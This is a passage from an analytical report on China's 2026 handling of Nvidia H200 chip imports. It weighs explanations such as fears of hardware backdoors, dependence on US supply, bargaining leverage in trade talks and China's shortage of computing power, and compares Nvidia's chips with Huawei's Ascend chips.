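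Nvidia replied the same evening that its chips had no backdoors and gave no one a way to access or control them remotely. It repeated the denial in August in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which was also addressed to Washington, where some policymakers wanted such controls. Nvidia argued that a built-in kill switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", because anyone who found out how it worked could use it. It cited the Clipper Chip of 1993, a US National Security Agency encryption chip with a backdoor for the government, in which researchers soon found flaws. The example supports Nvidia's argument, but it also reminds suspicious readers in Beijing that an American agency once promoted a chip with a backdoor.

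Even after the denial, a People's Daily commentary in August asked how China could trust Nvidia without convincing proof, according to Wang and Delach. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported on 12 August that over the previous few weeks authorities had sent a range of companies notices discouraging purchases. The notices were firmest about government and national-security work, whether by state enterprises or private companies.

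The Financial Times gave a different account of the regulators' motives. Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips* summarises the FT's report that officials found Lutnick's remarks "insulting" and looked for ways to stop companies from buying the H20. The internet regulator told ByteDance, Alibaba and others not to place new orders until it had finished a national security review. The state planning agency asked companies to avoid Nvidia chips altogether.

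If this account is right, the regulator raised the backdoor complaint at least partly because it had legal powers over security risks but not over insults or American industrial strategy. Officials may still have believed the complaint. Lutnick's interview, the ministry's warning and a new White House plan to study location checks on chips all came within about a week of each other, so their order doesn't show which mattered most.

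### What location verification would have required

The regulator was right that American lawmakers wanted to track exported chips. On 8 May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025) in the U.S. Senate, aiming to stop smuggling. The bill would require every advanced AI chip to have some form of location verification before export, starting within 180 days of becoming law. Exporters would have to tell the Commerce Department if they learned that a chip had moved, changed hands or been "subjected to tampering". The department could keep a register of each chip's location and current user.

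Location verification can work by timing a chip's replies. A server in a known place sends the chip a coded message that only that chip can answer correctly, and measures how long the answer takes. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within two milliseconds, it cannot be more than 200 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel both ways. A chip smuggled to Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, would need at least 45 milliseconds. Exporters could build the feature into new chips or add it to existing ones through software, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* (2026).

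A check of this kind measures only distance. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an American advocacy group that supports the bill, says the method it favours protects privacy and does not enable government surveillance. Washington would learn little from locating an H200 in an Alibaba data centre, because the export licence already names the buyer. The check would matter if the chip later moved, for example to a military laboratory.

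The bill would also have required the Commerce Department to study "workload verification" (checking what a chip is computing) and ways to change how illicitly acquired chips function. Altering a chip remotely is close to what the Chinese regulator meant by remote shutdown. So each of the regulator's fears matched something in the bill, though only location checks would have been compulsory from the start.

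American critics also thought the plan was risky. *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, from the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, argued that the location feature could compromise the systems that use the chips. The bill ordered a study of whether additional mechanisms would introduce new vulnerabilities.

None of this shows that the H20 or the H200 had such features. The bill was not law when the regulator summoned Nvidia or when Beijing blocked the H200 in January. A House committee approved a version in March 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). In July, supporters expected to attach the measure to the annual defence bill (Senator Banks's office website, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). A June text (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) began more cautiously, with an assessment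 of possible mechanisms and incentives for companies to adopt them.

The bill still gave Beijing a reason to be cautious about the chips it was buying in 2026. As introduced, it would have let the Commerce Department verify the location of chips that companies had already exported. Because software can check a chip's location, a Chinese buyer could inspect an H200 on arrival, find nothing, and still face demands for location checks a year later.

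### The detour through the United States

Under the American terms for the H200, every chip had to travel from Taiwan to the United States, for testing and so that Washington could collect its 25%, before going on to China. In December 2025, TrendForce (2025) cited a Wall Street Journal report that the chips would undergo a special security review on the way. The stop in the United States created a new worry for Beijing, which could see it as an opportunity for American agencies to handle chips bound for Chinese data centres.

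Reuters reported on 14 May 2026 that the routing had "prompted unease in Beijing over potential tampering or hidden vulnerabilities" (*US reportedly clears sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to 10 Chinese firms*, carried by Daily Sabah). Reuters did not identify who was uneasy, and its sources described the arrangement mainly as a way around American legal limits on export fees.

The legal explanation is convincing, and the test has a narrow purpose. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes it as a check that the chips perform as the applicant says. The test protects the United States against selling chips that are too powerful, but it doesn't show a Chinese buyer whether anyone has tampered with them.

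How much the detour through America adds to the risk depends on whom Beijing distrusts. Nvidia designs the H200 and writes its basic software, so it could install a backdoor even if no chips passed through America. The detour matters more if Beijing trusts Nvidia but suspects that American agencies might tamper with the chips without the company's knowledge. The agencies would have to alter a large number of chips, or pick out those going to customers they want to target, without Nvidia or the buyers noticing.

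The route was public by December, so Chinese officials could have had it in mind when they imposed the January block. But the report of their unease came four months later, when they were explaining a different delay, which makes it better evidence of their views in spring 2026 than in January.

### Who would need protection from a backdoor?

Nobody has publicly shown a backdoor in the H20 or the H200. This is only limited evidence that none exists, because no buyer can check all of an H200's tens of billions of transistors, and a state that found a backdoor might keep quiet and study it. Still, Chinese inspectors had plenty of opportunity to look. In December 2025, a Reuters review of procurement documents found that dozens of Chinese universities and research institutes had bought or tried to buy H200s.

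One would-be buyer was the air force's medical university in Xi'an, which invited bids in August 2025 to supply eight H200s for medical AI and biosurveillance research. That same month, officials were warning companies against using the H20 for government work. In November 2026, *NVIDIA H200 AI Chips Slipped Past US Bans Into Chinese Military University* (Leong, 2026) reported on procurement records showing that a university with close ties to military research had acquired the chip.

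These buyers evidently did not think the H200 was too dangerous to use. They may have felt safe because they could keep a few chips on a network with no outside connection, where a backdoor would have trouble sending data or receiving commands. One university's tender also doesn't show what the central government thinks. But if China's leaders strongly feared spying, a military university should have shared that fear before ByteDance did.

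The January approval is even harder to reconcile with a fear that the H200 leaked data. Tencent runs WeChat, China's main messaging app, and Alibaba rents computing power to other companies, so both would have been strange choices for the first 400,000 chips if Chinese officials had believed this. Nothing in the reports suggests that anyone inspected the chips or obtained new guarantees from Nvidia between 14 and 28 January.

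Officials could have distrusted the chip and still approved ByteDance's purchase in the same month if they considered the risk acceptable for a shopping app but not for a ministry. The notices of August 2025 made roughly this distinction, as did the plan that Bloomberg reported on 8 January 2026, which allowed commercial uses but generally excluded military and state ones.

China also has a legal procedure for restricting foreign chips only in sensitive systems. On 31 March 2023, the internet regulator opened a cybersecurity review of Micron, an American maker of memory chips, and on 21 May it announced that Micron had failed. Operators of critical infrastructure had to stop buying Micron's products. Private companies could keep buying them, although Geopolitechs notes that many became wary. A similar ruling on the H200 would have kept it out of sensitive systems without stopping it at the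 border. But customs officers were told to stop every H200, including those for companies that Beijing was about to approve. Fear of backdoors therefore explains the block poorly, though it can explain some of the conditions on the approval.

### What a company stood to lose in April 2025

For the fear about supply, Chinese companies did not have to speculate. They had already lived through a halt.

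ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had asked Nvidia for about a million H20s, ideally by the end of May 2025, according to Nikkei Asia's *ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent stockpile billions worth of Nvidia chips*. The chips were roughly a year's supply and cost more than $12 billion. Orders from all Chinese companies reached at least $16 billion in the first three months of the year, as Liu reported in *Nvidia Faces Dilemma After Chinese Firms Rush to Order $16 Billion*, and $18 billion by mid-April.

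Then the US government imposed its licence requirement. Nvidia learned of it on 9 April and disclosed it on 15 April. *Nvidia kept some China customers in the dark*, by Potkin and Mo, reports that the company gave at least some major customers no warning in between. Chinese cloud companies still expected deliveries by the end of the year, and even Nvidia's sales team in China did not seem to know about the requirement.

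Nvidia's quarterly results (2025) show that it sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the three months to 27 April, about a quarter of the $18 billion on order. Suppose a cloud company had ordered 100,000 H20s and received a quarter of them. The 25,000 chips it had would keep working, and it would not have to pay for the rest. But it might already have leased buildings, arranged electricity and bought network equipment for all 100,000. It would also have to postpone the services it had planned to run on the missing chips, or find substitutes and adapt its software to them.

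Eugene Lee, an AI engineer in Hong Kong, told Nikkei Asia that Chinese chips or rented computing could partly replace the H20 for small and medium-sized models, but that a shortage could significantly limit the use of large ones. Chinese data centre companies were meanwhile speeding up their tests of Huawei's chips so that they could switch.

The companies took the halt calmly. An executive at one of their suppliers said that the companies had expected it and had not changed their plans for new data centres. They had begun stockpiling H20s in 2024 to prepare, and they were looking for ways to use Nvidia chips outside China.

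Nvidia also suffered, taking a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and purchase commitments it no longer needed. This was discouraging for Chinese customers, because it showed that Washington could cut off their supply even when Nvidia badly wanted to keep selling.

### Why one relaxation did not restore trust

In December 2025, the state newspaper Economic Daily argued, in Wang and Delach's summary, that a temporary loosening could not repair the distrust that erratic American policy had caused, because Chinese companies would still worry about interruptions and renewed scrutiny. Washington had banned the H20 and allowed it again within about three months, and it could do the same with the H200.

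Signs of this appeared in Washington on 14 January, the day Reuters reported the customs instruction. Members of Congress and expert witnesses at a House hearing were overwhelmingly sceptical of the new chip policy, according to Mayer Brown. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, urged Congress to reverse it. The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, had already introduced a bill that would require the government to notify Congress 30 days before licensing such a sale.

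Lutnick's remarks are ambiguous evidence. A seller who wants its customers addicted has good reason to keep supplying them, so his stated plan made another sudden halt less likely for a while. But Chinese officials also learned from his remarks that the sales were meant to make China dependent. Once Chinese developers could not easily do without American chips, a threat to withhold them would be much more powerful.

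Officials and companies seem to have drawn opposite conclusions from the H20 halt. A company that expects a ban has good reason to buy as much as it can beforehand, as ByteDance and others did in early 2025. But for a government that wants the country to be able to withstand a ban, a rush to buy American chips is part of the problem. In January 2026, Beijing asked companies to pause H200 orders, reportedly in part to prevent such stockpiling.

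### A cap or a ban?

Fear of losing American supply does not by itself justify refusing all of it, because a ban guarantees the shortage that buyers fear. Suppose a company needs 100 new units of computing power every year and Chinese suppliers can provide 60. If the company buys the other 40 from Nvidia and Washington stops the sales a year later, it will be 40 units short in the second year. If Beijing bans the purchases from the start, the company will be 40 units short in both years.

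Buying American chips leaves a company worse off than avoiding them only if it weakens Chinese suppliers. The company might buy 80 units from Nvidia and only 20 from Chinese suppliers, who would then have less reason to expand. If American supply stopped in the second year, the company could be up to 80 units short. This risk grows with the share of American chips, so a government worried about it would limit purchases rather than ban them. A complete ban makes sense only if even small purchases would set Chinese chips back, which is an argument for protecting Chinese chipmakers rather than for distrusting American supply.

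The January approval looks like such a limit. Nvidia could also fill the approved orders from stock, which left Washington less time to interfere. In July 2026, Chinese officials planned another limited round, perhaps of fewer than 200,000 chips, and asked companies how many they needed and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Officials would want this information if they were trying to limit dependence on American chips.

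Concern about dependence also seems to have grown after January. Reuters reported on 14 May that China's cabinet, the State Council, had recently issued two regulations on supply-chain security. One source said these had set off a government-wide search for foreign dependencies in critical technology. The regulations help explain why officials were vetting H200 orders in the spring, but came too late to explain the January block.

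Fear of a supply interruption explains Beijing's blocking of imports least well when the chips have already arrived. *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in November 2026 while Beijing withheld permission to bring them into the mainland. Reuters attributed this to reluctance to rely more on American technology. But Washington could no longer stop Nvidia from making or shipping those chips. Keeping them out would protect China from a future halt only if using them made Chinese companies slower to adopt domestic ones.

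## Bargaining with Washington

Reuters also suggested on 14 January that Beijing might be using the H200 to bargain. On this view, Chinese officials stopped the imports to see what Washington would offer in return for resuming them, because they wanted a US concession more than they wanted the chip. That concession might be an end to the controls that keep Chinese factories from making better chips.

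### The case for a negotiating move

Two analysts made this argument in the Reuters story, which GDN Online carried in a longer version. Reva Goujon of Rhodium Group said Beijing was pushing to see what "bigger concessions" it could get to "dismantle US-led tech controls". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, said Beijing believed that Washington was "desperate to sell AI chips to China" and would make concessions to get the purchases approved.

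Recent experience gave Chinese officials some reason to believe this. After they blocked the H20 in 2025, Trump offered them the far more powerful H200. *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi* (2026), a Bloomberg story published in The Star, later described the events in the same order. Officials could conclude that refusing one chip had led to the offer of a better one, and that refusing the H200 might lead to an offer of Blackwell. The Council on Foreign Relations published a commentary in December, before the block, predicting that China could come back demanding "the Blackwell or something else".

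Beijing's block on the H20 may have had little to do with Trump's offer. Nvidia had lobbied for the sale, and White House officials were reportedly impressed by Huawei's progress. But the bargaining explanation depends on what Chinese officials believed had persuaded Washington, and they could easily have credited their own refusal of the H20.

American officials had also talked openly about trading chips for other things. According to Rhodium Group, the Trump administration first said in July 2025 that it had always meant the H20 ban as a bargaining chip. Lutnick suggested lifting the ban was a concession in return for rare-earth magnets, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told the Senate there would be no such exchange. Rhodium Group concluded that Beijing "may as well try to press for further concessions". In December, Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Nvidia Shift Hands Xi an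 Opening on Security Curbs* (2025) discussed the H200 and raised the question of how far Trump would go to steady relations with Xi.

Goujon's firm had therefore predicted this behaviour six months before the block, which supports her view but also made her likely to see the block as confirmation. Reuters quoted both her and McGuire as outside analysts, but McGuire wants tighter export controls, and a White House that looks too eager to sell helps his case.

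### The trade truce and Trump's visit

Trump and Xi had met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025 and agreed to a one-year truce in their trade war. The truce centred on two measures from the preceding weeks. On 29 September, the United States had extended its blacklist of Chinese companies to any subsidiary in which they owned at least half. Analysts cited in The Nightly's *Trump–Xi meeting* said the change, known as the Affiliates Rule, could affect some 20,000 Chinese entities. On 9 October, China had announced a licensing regime for exports of rare earths, metals used in the strong magnets in cars and weapons.

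Each government suspended its measure for a year. Washington also dropped a threatened 100% tariff on Chinese goods and paused some existing tariffs, as Fortune (2025) reported. In return, China promised to end its retaliation against American chip manufacturers, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025).

Under the truce, Beijing could no longer restrict rare earths without openly breaking its word. Telling Chinese companies not to buy an American chip was a milder way to apply pressure. A published ban on the H200 might have looked like the retaliation China had promised to end, whereas Beijing could easily deny or withdraw an unwritten instruction to buy only when "necessary". That might explain why officials put nothing in writing, but they had handled the H20 the same way before the truce.

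When Beijing blocked the H200 in January, Trump was due to visit in April. He had reason to settle disputes beforehand if he wanted the visit to succeed, and analysts told Reuters that the block might be meant to build leverage for the talks. The White House postponed the trip after American and Israeli strikes on Iran, and Trump and Xi met on 14 and 15 May.

Chinese officials summoned the technology companies on 13 January, the day the US Commerce Department released its rule. This timing is weaker evidence of bargaining than it seems, because Beijing had to decide then whether to let the chips in, whatever its motive.

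Some Chinese commentary had treated the H200 as something China had already won, including a Caixin piece that called Trump's offer a diplomatic victory and a continuation of the "rare earths for chips" exchange. If officials agreed, they would have had little reason to refuse the chip unless they thought they could get something better.

### How a refusal becomes leverage

When China refuses H200 chips it wants, both China and the United States lose. If the United States loses more, it has more reason to end the dispute by offering a concession, but if China loses more, China will give in first. The tactic also fails if Washington expects China to buy the chips anyway, because Washington can then wait and offer nothing.

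The sale was probably not worth more to Washington than to Beijing. At the reported price, the 25% charge would bring the US government about $2.7 billion on the 400,000 chips approved in January and about $13.5 billion on all the reported orders. Both sums are small for a government of that size. The administration also wanted to keep Chinese developers using American technology, but the value of that is harder to estimate.

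Nvidia had more at stake, but estimates of how much vary widely. Tom's Hardware cited analysts who thought normal exports would restore $3.5 billion to $4 billion of annual revenue from China, while analysts cited by Asia Times put the H200 alone at more than $14 billion. By May, Nvidia still wanted the business but assumed no H200 sales in China in its revenue forecasts.

Washington was also divided. Many members of Congress thought the sale was dangerous, so a Chinese refusal gave them what they wanted. McGuire's word "desperate" could describe the White House and Nvidia at most. The division limited Beijing's leverage, because Congress can write chip controls into law regardless of what the president promises.

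How much China would lose by refusing the chips depended on how badly it needed them. The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) argued that China did not even want them and was gaining leverage from American fear of trade disruption. If so, Beijing lost almost nothing by refusing. But at best this describes the government, since Chinese companies had reportedly placed very large orders.

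Those orders also made the refusal harder to believe, because any American negotiator could read about them and about the grey market, where Chinese buyers paid more than Nvidia's price. But Beijing had by then kept out the H20 for about five months despite similar demand, which showed that it could overrule its technology companies.

Rare earths meet both conditions much better. China's controls on them caused widespread disruption in American car and aerospace factories, according to the Miami Herald, and nobody doubted that Beijing would use them because it already had. In May 2026, Rush Doshi, also of the Council on Foreign Relations, wrote in *At the Trump-Xi Summit, China Will Have the Upper Hand* that China was still occasionally holding back supplies despite the truce. With this stronger leverage, Beijing had less need to pressure Washington by blocking its own companies' chip imports.

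### What Beijing might have wanted in return

China's best-documented request was for looser controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip and that Chinese designers need for their own products. In August 2025, the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials had told experts in Washington that they wanted the US to relax its export restrictions on this memory as part of a trade deal (summarized by Reuters in Dawn's *China wants US to relax AI chip-export controls for trade deal*, 2025). An insider warned the Financial Times that relaxing them would be "a gift to Huawei and SMIC", according to Semafor's *China pushes for looser chip controls in US trade talks* (2025).

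Beijing was also reportedly concerned about chipmaking equipment, but the reports date from the spring. Before the May summit, Chinese ministries publicly attacked the MATCH Act, a bill in Congress that would tighten controls on exports of such equipment and give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to adopt similar rules. Lin Jian, a foreign ministry spokesman, called it "malicious blocking and suppression", according to The Next Web's *Chip export controls were not a major topic in Beijing*. China was trying to prevent a new restriction, a smaller request than removing the existing ones.

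China had already bargained for relief from company blacklists and obtained some in the Busan truce. It may have wanted more in exchange for allowing H200 imports, but this is a guess. Brookings' *Beyond trade*, a commentary on Beijing's aims for the May summit, predicted that China would ask Washington to lift sanctions on over 1,000 Chinese companies and loosen controls on semiconductors and AI.

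Outsiders are also guessing when they say Beijing was holding out for Blackwell chips. Trump had encouraged hopes of a Blackwell deal by announcing before the Busan meeting that he and Xi would "be speaking about Blackwells". Afterwards he said, "We're not talking about Blackwell", as Tom's Hardware's *U.S. and China agree on one year tariff truce* reported.

These demands would serve different policies. Memory and equipment would help China make its own AI chips, so a government committed to self-reliance would willingly forgo some Nvidia chips to get them. In that case, protecting Chinese chipmakers and bargaining with Washington would be parts of one strategy. Blackwell chips would make China more dependent on Nvidia, so a government worried about depending on the H200 would have even more reason to worry about Blackwell.

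Easing controls on chipmaking equipment was also among the concessions Washington was least likely to make. Rhodium Group distinguished "transactional" controls, which the United States imposes to bargain, from "foundational" ones, which it imposes to hold back Chinese chipmaking. In 2025, for example, Washington imposed a transactional control on chip design software before one round of talks and later withdrew it. Rhodium Group classed the equipment controls as foundational and expected the Trump administration to keep them. It noted that Nvidia would also want them to stay, because they limit how many chips Huawei can make.

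According to the Brookings commentary, China was ready to buy soybeans, energy and Boeing aircraft, and perhaps to give American service companies and investors wider access. Doshi also expected China to offer to buy Boeing aircraft and soybeans. Neither mentioned approval of H200 imports, which would be a strange omission if Beijing had been holding back approval to offer it at the summit.

### The May summit

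Many people expected chips to come up during Trump's visit to Beijing, and Jensen Huang joined the delegation at the last minute. But on 15 May, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer told Bloomberg TV that "we did not talk about chip export controls at the meeting". He said that whether to import the H200 was a "sovereign decision" for China.

Trump told reporters the same day that the H200 "did come up". He blamed Beijing for holding back the purchases and said that "something could happen on that". His account is compatible with Greer's if the leaders discussed Chinese purchases but not American controls. Greer also said that American executives had raised their own companies' concerns at the summit, so Huang may have brought up the chip himself.

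Greer had reason to play down the subject, because any hint of a deal on chip controls would have angered Congress. Still, his account that the two sides did not discuss relief from the controls at this summit counts against the bargaining explanation. If Beijing had blocked the H200 in January to win such relief, the summit was the occasion to ask for it. Beijing had raised the controls with Washington before. According to McGuire, when the two governments held their only dialogue on AI safety in 2024, Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent diplomats who complained about the controls.

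The public results contained nothing on chips either. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid* noted that neither government's summary of the talks explicitly mentioned technology competition. The leaders agreed to create a Board of Investment and a Board of Trade, which was to discuss lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods from each side. They did not extend the truce. The American licences for about ten Chinese buyers, reported that week, made the H200 easier to buy but offered Beijing only the chip it was already refusing.

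The Financial Times, cited by Asia Times, reported that Chinese customs then began blocking another Nvidia product, the RTX 5090D V2, on 15 May, the day Trump's delegation left. This video game graphics card is from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and Nvidia had weakened it to comply with American export rules. Some Chinese developers used it for AI work because they could not buy stronger Blackwell chips.

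The ban was badly timed as a bargaining move, because a threat is most useful while negotiations are still under way. Its date does make it look like a reply to a disappointing summit. A columnist for the Chinese site Kdnet, quoted by Asia Times, thought the ban closed a "back channel" to Blackwell computing power and showed that China no longer wanted even weakened foreign chips. Such a policy would make more sense for a government that wanted its developers to use Chinese products than for one trying to obtain full-strength Blackwell chips. However, buyers could still get the RTX 5080, an Nvidia card that performs several times better than the best Chinese one.

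### September and November

Trump received Xi in Washington on 24 September. Bessent said the two sides had agreed to extend the truce by two months, and *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026) reported that the extension pushed technology restrictions into the next round of talks. The meeting also launched a government dialogue on AI but left technology competition unresolved, according to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026). Rao's *Trump and Xi conclude Washington visit that was short on substance* (2026) listed the other results as small trade concessions, more student visas and two pandas for the Atlanta zoo.

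In the days before the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the United States instead widened its restrictions on China's access to AI technology, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, as China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) reported. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said Beijing needed to stop "this spiral of additional export controls".

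The summit produced no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026). In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) gives the truce's new expiry date as 10 January 2027 and expects the leaders to meet again in Miami in December.

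Ten months after the block, Beijing had won no visible concession on memory, equipment or Blackwell chips, and was trying to stop new controls. The bargaining explanation could still be right, because governments often bargain and fail. But if McGuire described Beijing's belief correctly, the belief was wrong, or at least Washington did not want the sale enough to loosen controls in return.

### An approval with no visible price

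The January approval is a bigger problem for this explanation. If Beijing had blocked the H200 to gain leverage for the April visit, it should have held out until then. Instead it reportedly approved more than 400,000 chips within two weeks, although Washington had made no public concessions. Some saw the approval as a goodwill gesture before the visit, which would be a different tactic from holding out for a better offer.

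The closest thing to an American concession came afterwards. In February, Reuters reported (in a story carried by The Standard as *Trump pauses China tech bans ahead of Xi summit*) that the Trump administration had shelved several measures against Chinese technology before the planned April summit. These included a ban on China Telecom's American operations and limits on sales of Chinese equipment to American data centres. Semafor's *Trump administration holds off on China tech curbs* (2026) described the pause as part of Trump's broader effort to improve relations.

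The administration may have paused these measures in return for the H200 approval, since the report appeared only two weeks later. But the measures concerned Chinese sales in the United States, and pausing them did not loosen controls on chips, memory or equipment. Both governments were also preparing for a summit and had reason to avoid quarrels even without an H200 deal.

A defender of the bargaining explanation can reply that Beijing conceded very little on 28 January. The approval came with conditions that officials had not yet settled. It covered about a fifth of the reported orders and did not require any chips to be imported for some time. Beijing could still stop the sales at any point, and it seems to have done so. In March, Huang said Nvidia was restarting H200 production to fill Chinese orders, but the buyers then could not complete them.

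Conditional approval might give Beijing more leverage than a flat ban. Washington has no reason to make concessions for a sale it thinks will never happen, and by approving some chips Beijing showed that it could allow imports. Once Nvidia had restarted production, it also had more to lose from another refusal and more reason to lobby the White House on China's behalf.

This reply makes the January approval compatible with bargaining, but if a ban, an approval and a delay all count as leverage, nothing Beijing does with the chip can be evidence against the explanation. Lizzi Lee, of the Asia Society Policy Institute, wrote after the May summit in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that Beijing had "slow-walked purchases amid internal debate" over dependence on American technology. Her account explains the same pattern more simply, because it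 attributes the hesitation to that debate and doesn't assume any demand on Washington.

Evidence of a demand from Beijing would settle much of the question, because a bargain needs terms that the other side knows. The Busan truce shows what such evidence could look like. Each side had published a measure, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Fox Business, Kharon reported, that Washington was suspending the Affiliates Rule "in return for" China's suspension of its rare-earth licensing. *United States and China Negotiate One Year Trade Deal*, by the law firm Wiley, describes the same exchange and dates the American suspension from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026.

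Nothing comparable exists for the H200. Chinese officials may have stated terms in private. An American negotiator's account of such terms would be strong evidence, especially if it dated from January. So would a decision by Washington to relax its controls on high-bandwidth memory within a few days of Beijing releasing the H200s waiting in Hong Kong.

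## The shortage of computing power in China

A shortage of computing power explains the January approval much better than the block, because it gives Beijing a reason to accept some H200s, while protection, distrust and bargaining are all reasons to refuse them. On this view, Chinese companies could not train competitive AI models on the chips available in China, and officials let in a limited number of H200s because nothing else would help soon enough.

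### The argument from need

Wendy Chang, a senior analyst at MERICS, called the purchases a "reality check" for China's AI chip ambitions. She wrote that the top AI companies still needed Nvidia's products to keep pace, despite claims of progress in Chinese chips and chipmaking equipment. Chang infers this need partly from the approval, so her view is not independent evidence that the need caused the approval. Independent evidence comes from the supply of Chinese AI chips, which according to MERICS were neither plentiful nor powerful enough for the companies building the largest models.

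Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association and a professor at Tsinghua University, made a similar case before the block. In early January he told the Global Times, a state-run newspaper, that "the rational flow of high-end computing resources" helps AI develop, Asia Times reported. In Longport's account of the interview, he said imports could relieve short-term demand but would not weaken China's determination to innovate independently.

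Wei's association represents the industry that imports might hurt, so his support means more than Alibaba's would. Trivium China's *Semiconductor industry veteran supports H200 chip imports* (2026) called him "highly influential with policymakers". But Yang and Li report in *China semiconductor leaders urge caution on Nvidia H200 deals* that he also warned companies to be careful about placing orders. Trivium China published its note on 12 January, the day before officials summoned the technology companies. If Wei was describing official thinking, officials already accepted the case for some imports when they imposed the block.

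Wang and Delach found the same argument in Chinese media, where its supporters said that China had enough ideas and engineers but too little compute. A company with too few fast chips takes longer over each training run, so its engineers can test fewer designs in a year. It also has less capacity left to run finished models for users. People's Daily acknowledged in July 2025 that the Nvidia chip then available to China could not train models with a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. Wang and Delach call this chip the H200, but at that date it must have been the H20. Securities Times reported that the H200 and its predecessor, the H100, were still favoured for work that involved a lot of training.

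TechNode (2025) cited a report by The Information that regulators had also summoned Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent in December to assess how many H200s they might want. Beijing therefore knew of the demand a month before the block. The shortage was as bad on 14 January as on 28 January, so it can explain why officials approved some chips but not why they changed course in those two weeks.

### Why training suffers most

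TechNode's sources said the H200 trained large models better than any Chinese chip, while Chinese chips were generally better suited to inference. Inference consists of separate requests, which a company can spread over many small groups of chips. If one group is slow or breaks down, only its own users wait. In training, thousands of chips work on a single model and must combine their results after each step before starting the next, so the slowest part of the system delays the rest.

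Memory is one possible bottleneck, because a chip's arithmetic circuits sit idle when data arrives from memory too slowly. Huawei has trouble getting enough high-bandwidth memory because American export controls cut off foreign supplies in December 2024. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, thinks this shortage explains the design of the Ascend 950PR, one of Huawei's new chips for 2026. Huawei built it for "prefill", the stage of inference in which a model processes the user's prompt. Prefill involves many calculations for each byte of data, so slow memory does less harm. The next stage, in which the model produces its answer piece by piece, depends much more on memory bandwidth.

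Huawei does better with the links between chips. Its CloudMatrix 384 system joins 384 Ascend chips across 16 racks, whereas an H200 server joins eight chips and Nvidia's Blackwell racks join 72. Connecting more chips partly makes up for the weakness of each one, but a larger system needs more switches and optical parts, which use electricity and sometimes fail. Huawei's next system, due in the last quarter of 2026, will join 8,192 chips, too many for all of them to exchange data at full speed at once. Data travelling between distant chips will pass through shared links that may be congested, so programmers will have to keep the heaviest traffic between neighbouring chips.

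That makes good software more important, and Huawei's CANN software is still immature. Epoch AI gives the example of DeepSeek, which tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia chips.

Clusters also become less reliable as the number of chips grows. Suppose each chip, with its cables and power supply, fails once every five years on average. In a cluster of 10,000 chips, something would fail about every four and a half hours. Engineers would then have to replace or bypass the faulty part and restart from the last saved copy of the model. If each chip were half as fast, the company would need 20,000 of them for the same work, and failures would happen twice as often even if the slower chips were just as reliable.

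### The H200 beside Huawei's chips

TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* gives the H200's speed as 3,958 trillion operations per second, 13 times that of the H20. This figure assumes the chip can skip half the calculations because they involve zeros, which is often untrue. Without this shortcut, the H200 performs about 2,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, six to seven times as many as the H20. Huawei's Ascend 950 performs about 1,000 trillion.

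The table compares the chips by total processing performance, the measure used in the American export rules. Epoch AI gives no separate figure for the 910C, but its estimates of Huawei's total output imply that one is equivalent to about 0.8 of an H200. The H200's memory and bandwidth figures come from Nvidia's published specifications.

| Chip | Mass production | Processing performance (H200 = 1) | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
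|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 2024 | 1 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB per second |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | early 2025 | about 0.8 | 128 GB | about 3.2 TB per second |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | early 2026 | about 0.5 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB per second |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | late 2026 | about 0.5 | up to 144 GB | 4 TB per second |

The older 910C ranks ahead of both versions of the 950. Many 910Cs contain pieces of silicon that TSMC made in Taiwan, whereas Huawei expects to rely much more on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC for the 950. SMIC's process produces more defects, and a large piece of silicon is more likely to contain one, so Huawei probably made the pieces smaller to get more working chips. According to TrendForce's *Huawei Unveils Ascend 950 with In-House HBM in 2026* (2025), however, the 950 has links two and a half times as fast and handles shorter numbers, which let a chip do more operations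 per second but with less precision.

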